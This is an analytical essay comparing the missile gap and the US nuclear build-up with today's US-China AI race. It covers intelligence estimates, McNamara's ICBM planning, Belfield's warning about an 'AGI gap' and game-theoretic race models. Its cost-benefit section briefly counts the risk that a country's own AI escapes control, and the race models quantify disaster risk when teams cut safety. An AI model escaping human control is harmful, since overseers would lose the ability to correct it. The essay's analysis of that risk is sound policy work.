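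One good objection to the comparison is that the missile gap rested on missiles no one had seen, while Chinese models are on thousands of computers outside China. Moonshot came within about two months of the American frontier with far less compute than its American competitors, so a nine-to-one advantage in chips evidently does not bring a proportional advantage in results. Compute also can't protect a lead from theft. Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take model weights or research secrets, and he says the companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. And if a lost lead in AI could never be recovered, as Thiessen fears, underestimating China would be worse than overestimating it.

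Theft is the most serious of these objections, since it could erase the advantage of months of research in a day. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and more chips to improve it, so theft would let China catch up but not necessarily pull ahead. Thiessen's point depends on a permanent lead, for which the evidence is weak. It also doesn't establish how likely China is to get ahead, because a disastrous outcome can still be improbable.

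Vagle's comparison is therefore a stronger objection to the forecast than to the present estimates. China's models really are close to America's, and several people with different interests and methods put the gap at less than a year. The belief that China would soon overtake America if America slowed down is much more like the 1958 belief that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles. It assumes that large-scale production will follow a real achievement, although the evidence on chips suggests otherwise.

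Neustadt and May would ask what new evidence should change that judgment. A Chinese model that outscored every American one would be a strong reason to revise it, as would a Chinese data centre on the scale of Colossus 2. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

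## What happens when a state acts on a wrong estimate of its rival

In September 1961 the U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force to between 10 and 25 missiles. That same month McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, recommended that the United States build more than a thousand ICBMs.

| Missiles | In place, mid-1961 | McNamara's plan, mid-1964 | McNamara's plan, mid-1967 | Air Force and Navy requests, mid-1967 |
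|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan | 42 | 249 | 231 | 249 |
| Minuteman | 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Polaris | 80 | 288 | 656 | 720 |
| Total | 122 | 1,137 | 1,887 | 3,569 |

The agencies had corrected their estimate of the current Soviet force, and McNamara knew that it was small. He put it at 25 to 50 launchers and called the Soviet build-up "deliberately paced, not a crash program". But he was planning for what the Soviet Union might have later. He wanted forces that could survive an attack, hit Soviet bases and missile sites, and still hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities, so the number of missiles he needed depended on the number of targets. He projected 1,350 to 2,200 targets for 1967. Between 450 and 1,300 of them were ICBM sites, nearly all of which the Soviet Union had not yet built.

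He rejected the much larger Air Force request partly because the United States would notice a bigger Soviet build-up in time, and could then deploy extra Minuteman missiles in about 26 months. The argument was sensible, but it also counted against much of his own plan.

### Why the United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles

Several of Kennedy's advisers thought McNamara's plan was too big. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, General Maxwell Taylor reported that most of those who had reviewed it could not justify forces of this size "on purely military grounds". The government already had 600 Minuteman missiles on order. For the next budget, McNamara wanted 100 more and the Air Force 600. The reviewers thought McNamara's own analysis would support a smaller force, especially given the latest intelligence.

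Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had worked through the numbers with the science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled concluding that 500 or 600 Minuteman missiles would be enough, along with half to two-thirds of the planned submarines. He thought a smaller arsenal would be enough to deter an attack, and a smaller Soviet force also meant fewer targets. He described the argument with McNamara's staff as a genuine intellectual disagreement, but gave two political reasons why McNamara's higher number was adopted. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and the Air Force still rejected the lower estimates of the Soviet force and wanted far more missiles than McNamara did.

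The mistake had already been awkward to admit. McNamara recalled in a WGBH interview that after he told reporters in February 1961 that the gap was in America's favour, Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for a rerun of the election. Taylor warned in his memorandum that much of the public now expected "ever-increasing" missile forces, and that the administration would have to work hard to persuade people to accept a slower pace.

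McNamara's staff also argued, with reason, that they had to allow for things going badly. Tables from 1963, published by the U.S. State Department, show how much Soviet industry American forces could expect to destroy in 1969 after absorbing a Soviet attack. They would destroy 57 percent with no Minuteman missiles and 88 percent with 1,200. On pessimistic assumptions, these figures fell to 30 and 51 percent. A planner who wanted to be able to destroy half of Soviet industry hardly needed Minuteman if things went roughly as predicted, but needed about 1,200 of the missiles to do it even in a bad case.

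The target changed several times. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* reported in 1963 that McNamara had cut the goal for 1969 from 1,300 to 1,200. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, Kaysen thought 950 could do almost the same job but did not press the point. The final target was 1,000.

By September 1967 the United States had those 1,000 missiles and 656 Polaris launchers. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. He defended planning for the worst plausible case but conceded that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

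Scholars disagree about how much of the build-up the missile gap caused. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* attributes the size of the missile force largely to politics and bargaining within the government. Ellsberg and Belfield give much more weight to the experts' false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. The false estimate seems to explain the start of the build-up better than its final size. The U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) lists among its planning factors the Gaither committee's call for 600 ICBMs, made at the height of the alarm. The last several hundred ICBMs came after McNamara and Kennedy knew that the Soviet Union was behind. By then the missile gap mattered mainly because Kennedy had made promises about it and voters had believed him.

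### The Gilpatric speech and the Soviet response

On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States was well ahead. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that after a Soviet surprise attack, American forces could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by striking first. He also announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman. The administration was telling Moscow that it had a comfortable lead and would increase it.

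Gilpatric later said in an interview that the speech had to do with Berlin, where the Soviet Union was threatening Western access, and with discussions among the NATO allies (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). An adversary who thinks its bluff is working may push harder, so the administration had good reason to let Khrushchev know that it knew he was bluffing.

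Belfield, following Ellsberg, thinks the speech did serious harm. *Are you really in a race?* says Gilpatric spoke during a Communist Party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin. Khrushchev had made a conciliatory move and received what looked like a public humiliation. In Belfield's account, the Soviet Union immediately responded with two nuclear tests, including the largest explosion in history on 30 October. But Khrushchev had announced the larger test to the congress on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech can't have caused it.

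A link with the Cuban Missile Crisis is more plausible. The Soviet Union had many shorter-range missiles, and putting some of them in Cuba in 1962 was a quick way to threaten American cities. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so it's hard to say how much the speech contributed.

The Soviet Union then built the large ICBM force that Americans had feared in 1958, and overtook the American total of just over 1,000 around 1969. By 1967 McNamara spoke of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon". In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argues that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overcome it. Taylor had raised a similar question about Minuteman in his 1961 memorandum, but said nobody could answer it with any confidence.

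The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a Virginia think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, rejects this account, noting that American restraint has often failed to produce Soviet or Russian restraint. For instance, supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences promised it would stop further Soviet ICBM deployments, but it did not. The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Albert Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he also described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programs.

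The evidence of American restraint is fair evidence against the idea that the Soviet Union simply copied the United States, but it doesn't show that a large American build-up had no effect. The Soviet Union was already developing a second generation of ICBMs in 1960, before Kennedy took office, so it would probably have built a sizeable force anyway. The American program, and then the retreat from Cuba, may have led it to build a larger force sooner. In September 1961, McNamara rejected an even larger American force partly because it might provoke an arms race.

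### Belfield's argument

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* combines the missile gap with the Manhattan Project in a single warning about AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists who feared a German bomb pressed for an American one and built it, although Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt.
2. Experts who feared Soviet missiles pressed for an American build-up and worked on the plans for it, although the Soviet Union decided in 1958 against a large force.
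3. Neither American crash program would have happened when it did without those experts.
4. The main effect of both was therefore to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner.
5. People who worry about the risks of AI could make the same mistake about an "AGI gap" with China.
6. They should be highly confident that a rival has a crash program before they support one of their own.

Belfield supports the fifth step with Ellsberg's description of life at RAND in the late 1950s. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and a colleague declined a generous pension because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. When he offered an opinion at his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg was delighted to find people who argued so frankly. Belfield expects readers who work on AI risk to recognize themselves.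 The resemblance is a useful warning that a close-knit group can lose its sense of proportion, but it isn't evidence that the group is wrong to expect a disaster.

The third and fourth steps are weaker for missiles than for the bomb. Belfield suggests that the missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years. But the United States had made Atlas an urgent program in the mid-1950s, and Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958, little more than a year after Sputnik. The missile gap could have affected how many ICBMs the United States built, but it could hardly have affected whether the country developed them. Experts also had less power than Belfield implies. Kaysen and Wiesner had the right information and access to the president, but they still lost the argument over how many missiles to build.

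Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One was that it relied on hindsight. In 1942 nobody could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, and that outcome would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. Belfield largely agreed. He said the scientists' actions from 1939 to 1942, and the missile experts' from around 1957 to 1959, were defensible on the evidence they had. He found it more striking that the programs continued after the truth came out, in 1944 and in 1961.

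That concession changes the lesson, because if the original decisions were reasonable, the experts failed later, when they kept working after the reason for the work had gone. Another reader's suggestion, that anyone in a race should keep checking that the race is still on, fits both cases better than Belfield's advice to check before starting.

The other objection was that two cases chosen because they went wrong can't show that people generally overestimate their rivals. Belfield replied that he wasn't trying to show this, but to give people a story they would remember, so that they would stop and ask whether they were in Ellsberg's position. He did think there were reasons to expect overestimates, including paranoia and the money that armed forces and their suppliers can make from a threat. He also gave the example of the Soviet Union, which in the 1970s built the largest biological weapons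 program in history, at least partly because it believed that the United States was ahead and would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969.

### Mistakes in the other direction

Belfield mentions underestimates only briefly, but they were important. The unexpectedly early Soviet atomic test of 1949 strengthened the case for the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it to continue in January 1950, although Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had advised against rushing to build one. An intelligence agency that underestimates a rival can therefore also cause a race.

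After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs swung from too high to too low. The 1965 National Intelligence Estimate projected 514 to 582 operational launchers for mid-1968. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* later raised the projection to between 600 and 700, and the Soviet Union passed 1,000 soon afterwards. Analysts may have been trying not to repeat the overestimate of 1958.

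In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1959 that American bombers were vulnerable, accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet missile deployments year after year. His complaint helped persuade President Ford's administration to try a competition between analysts. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts. The best-known group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, came to be called Team B.

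Team B concluded that the CIA had badly underrated both Soviet forces and Soviet ambitions, but it made large errors of its own. It predicted that the Soviet Union would probably have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235. Pipes continued to insist that Team B had been right about Soviet strategy, and the Soviet military did plan to fight a nuclear war to its own advantage if one began. But Soviet political leaders also tried hard to avoid such a war, and Team B did not clearly distinguish the military's plans from the leaders' intentions. Bush had appointed critics who already agreed that the CIA was too complacent. A competition like this also needs critics who think the agency overstates the threat.

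A writer in The New York Review of Books argued that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the official "worst case". Wohlstetter's complaint that analysts guessed too low could still be true. If analysts predict 500 missiles, with a worst case of 1,500, and the Soviet Union builds 1,000, the prediction is too low even though the worst case is too high.

Much then depends on which end of the range people hear about. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives a later example. A 1999 intelligence estimate included both likely and possible outcomes but began with the worst, such as that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the following decade, which it did not do.

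### When a crash program is worth the risk

The history doesn't give a reliable rule for whether a state should raise or lower its estimate of a rival. A decision also depends on how much harm would come from overestimating the rival and how much from underestimating it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose that a crash program costs r whether or not the rival has one. If the rival does have one and we do nothing, we lose M. Our own program would avert a fraction q of that loss. Let p be the probability that the rival has a program. Without a program, our expected loss is pM. With one, it is r + p(1 − q)M. The program is worth having only if

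p > r/(qM)

| Cost of program (r) | Loss if rival wins (M) | Fraction averted (q) | Probability above which the program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | Never |

In the first row, the program costs little compared with the disaster it prevents, so a 10 percent chance of a rival is enough to justify it. The scientists of 1942 were in roughly this position. They thought a German program was likely, and they feared a German victory far more than the cost of building a bomb. Belfield's demand for high confidence would have been too strict for them. He worries that people will call for a crash program once they think a rival has more than a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI first, but under the first row's assumptions they would be right.

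The second row shows what changes if the program is itself dangerous. r then includes the chance that our own AI escapes our control, as well as the money. Raising r from 1 to 5 raises the required probability from 10 to 50 percent. In the third row, the dangerous program averts only half the loss, so it wouldn't be worth running even if we were certain that the rival had one. Much of the disagreement about an AGI program is about r and q, so better intelligence about China would not settle it.

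The rule also gives the value of checking whether the rival has a program. Suppose the chance that it does is 30 percent, and r and q are both 1. Building immediately means a loss of 1. Checking first and building only if necessary would reduce the expected loss to 0.3, so the information is worth 0.7. If r is 5 instead, the best choice without checking is to do nothing, with an expected loss of 3. Checking first would reduce this to 1.5, so the information is worth 1.5, more than twice as much as before. Checking therefore matters more when the program is dangerous, provided it doesn't take so long that the rival wins in the meantime.

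But the rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Take r as 1, q as 0.5 and p as 30 percent. The expected loss is then 2.5 from building and 3 from doing nothing, so building looks better. But if building raises the chance of a rival program to 60 percent, the expected loss from building rises to 4 and doing nothing is better. The dispute over the Soviet response to Minuteman matters here because it is about how much one side's program increases the other's.

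### When information makes a race more dangerous

Reliable information can only help a government that is deciding alone, but it can also do harm when two sides are racing and each responds to what the other can do. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it.

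Each team in the model has a capability between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. The model also includes the level of enmity between teams. At the highest level, a team dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

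Suppose two such teams have the greatest possible enmity and know each other's capabilities. The weaker team can give up all its precautions to catch up, so the stronger one can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. If its capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.7, the highest safety level that keeps it ahead is 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 1 or more would allow complete safety.

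Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare three situations, which differ in how much the teams know. With two teams and the greatest enmity, the average risks work out as follows:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average risk, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Average risk, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | Same for both teams | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | Half its capability | 67% | 33% |
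| Both teams' | Its lead, up to 1 | 67% | 42% |

In these examples, knowing more never reduces the average risk. Teams that know nothing choose the same precautions, because neither can tell whether it needs to cut them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, since it would otherwise probably lose. The risks are lower in the last column because capabilities vary more there, so a team gains less by cutting its precautions.

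The average also hides a large difference between close and distant rivals. When capabilities run from 0 to 1, the risk is 50 percent before the teams know the gap between them. It rises to 80 percent if they discover that the gap is 0.2 and falls to 20 percent if they discover that it is 0.8.

If enmity is half as great, the leader can apply twice as much safety with the same lead, because the follower is less desperate to win. With a lead of 0.2, the risk falls from 80 to 60 percent. A government can therefore do harm by exaggerating how badly its rival would behave after winning, even if it judges the rival's strength correctly.

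Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They compare the same three situations but add luck, so a small lead makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead makes a bigger difference, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, and cut corners to win when they discover they are close. In their model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a more pessimistic result because it assumes a maximally decisive race, in which the highest score always wins.

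Some people believe that superintelligence would give its first owner permanent control, which would make the race highly decisive. If they are right, publishing an accurate estimate that shows China close behind could make both countries less careful, but if they are wrong, openness is probably safer.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The game was simplified, and its players faced no real disaster. But if officials behave similarly, a government that wrongly believes it is behind, as in the missile gap, will take more risks than one that knows it is ahead.

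The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a state that really is behind does not always gamble. In the model, a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Hatz reports from this line of research that work on safety can increase the danger if it encourages states to deploy an immature system sooner.

None of these models fits 1961 very well. The two countries learned that they were far apart, which according to the models should have reduced the competition, but both went on to build hundreds more missiles. A nuclear arms race has no finish line, so the Soviet Union could not simply accept defeat and stop. The Air Force and the 1960 election also contributed a lot to the American build-up, and the models leave out domestic politics.

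Belfield's advice is consistent with the models, because he mainly wants governments to find out whether a rival has a crash program at all. If it has none, there is no second team in the race and no reason to cut precautions. The danger arises when the rival does have a program and the race is close. The government can still propose limits on both sides, but it would need good information about the rival's program to know whether the rival was complying.
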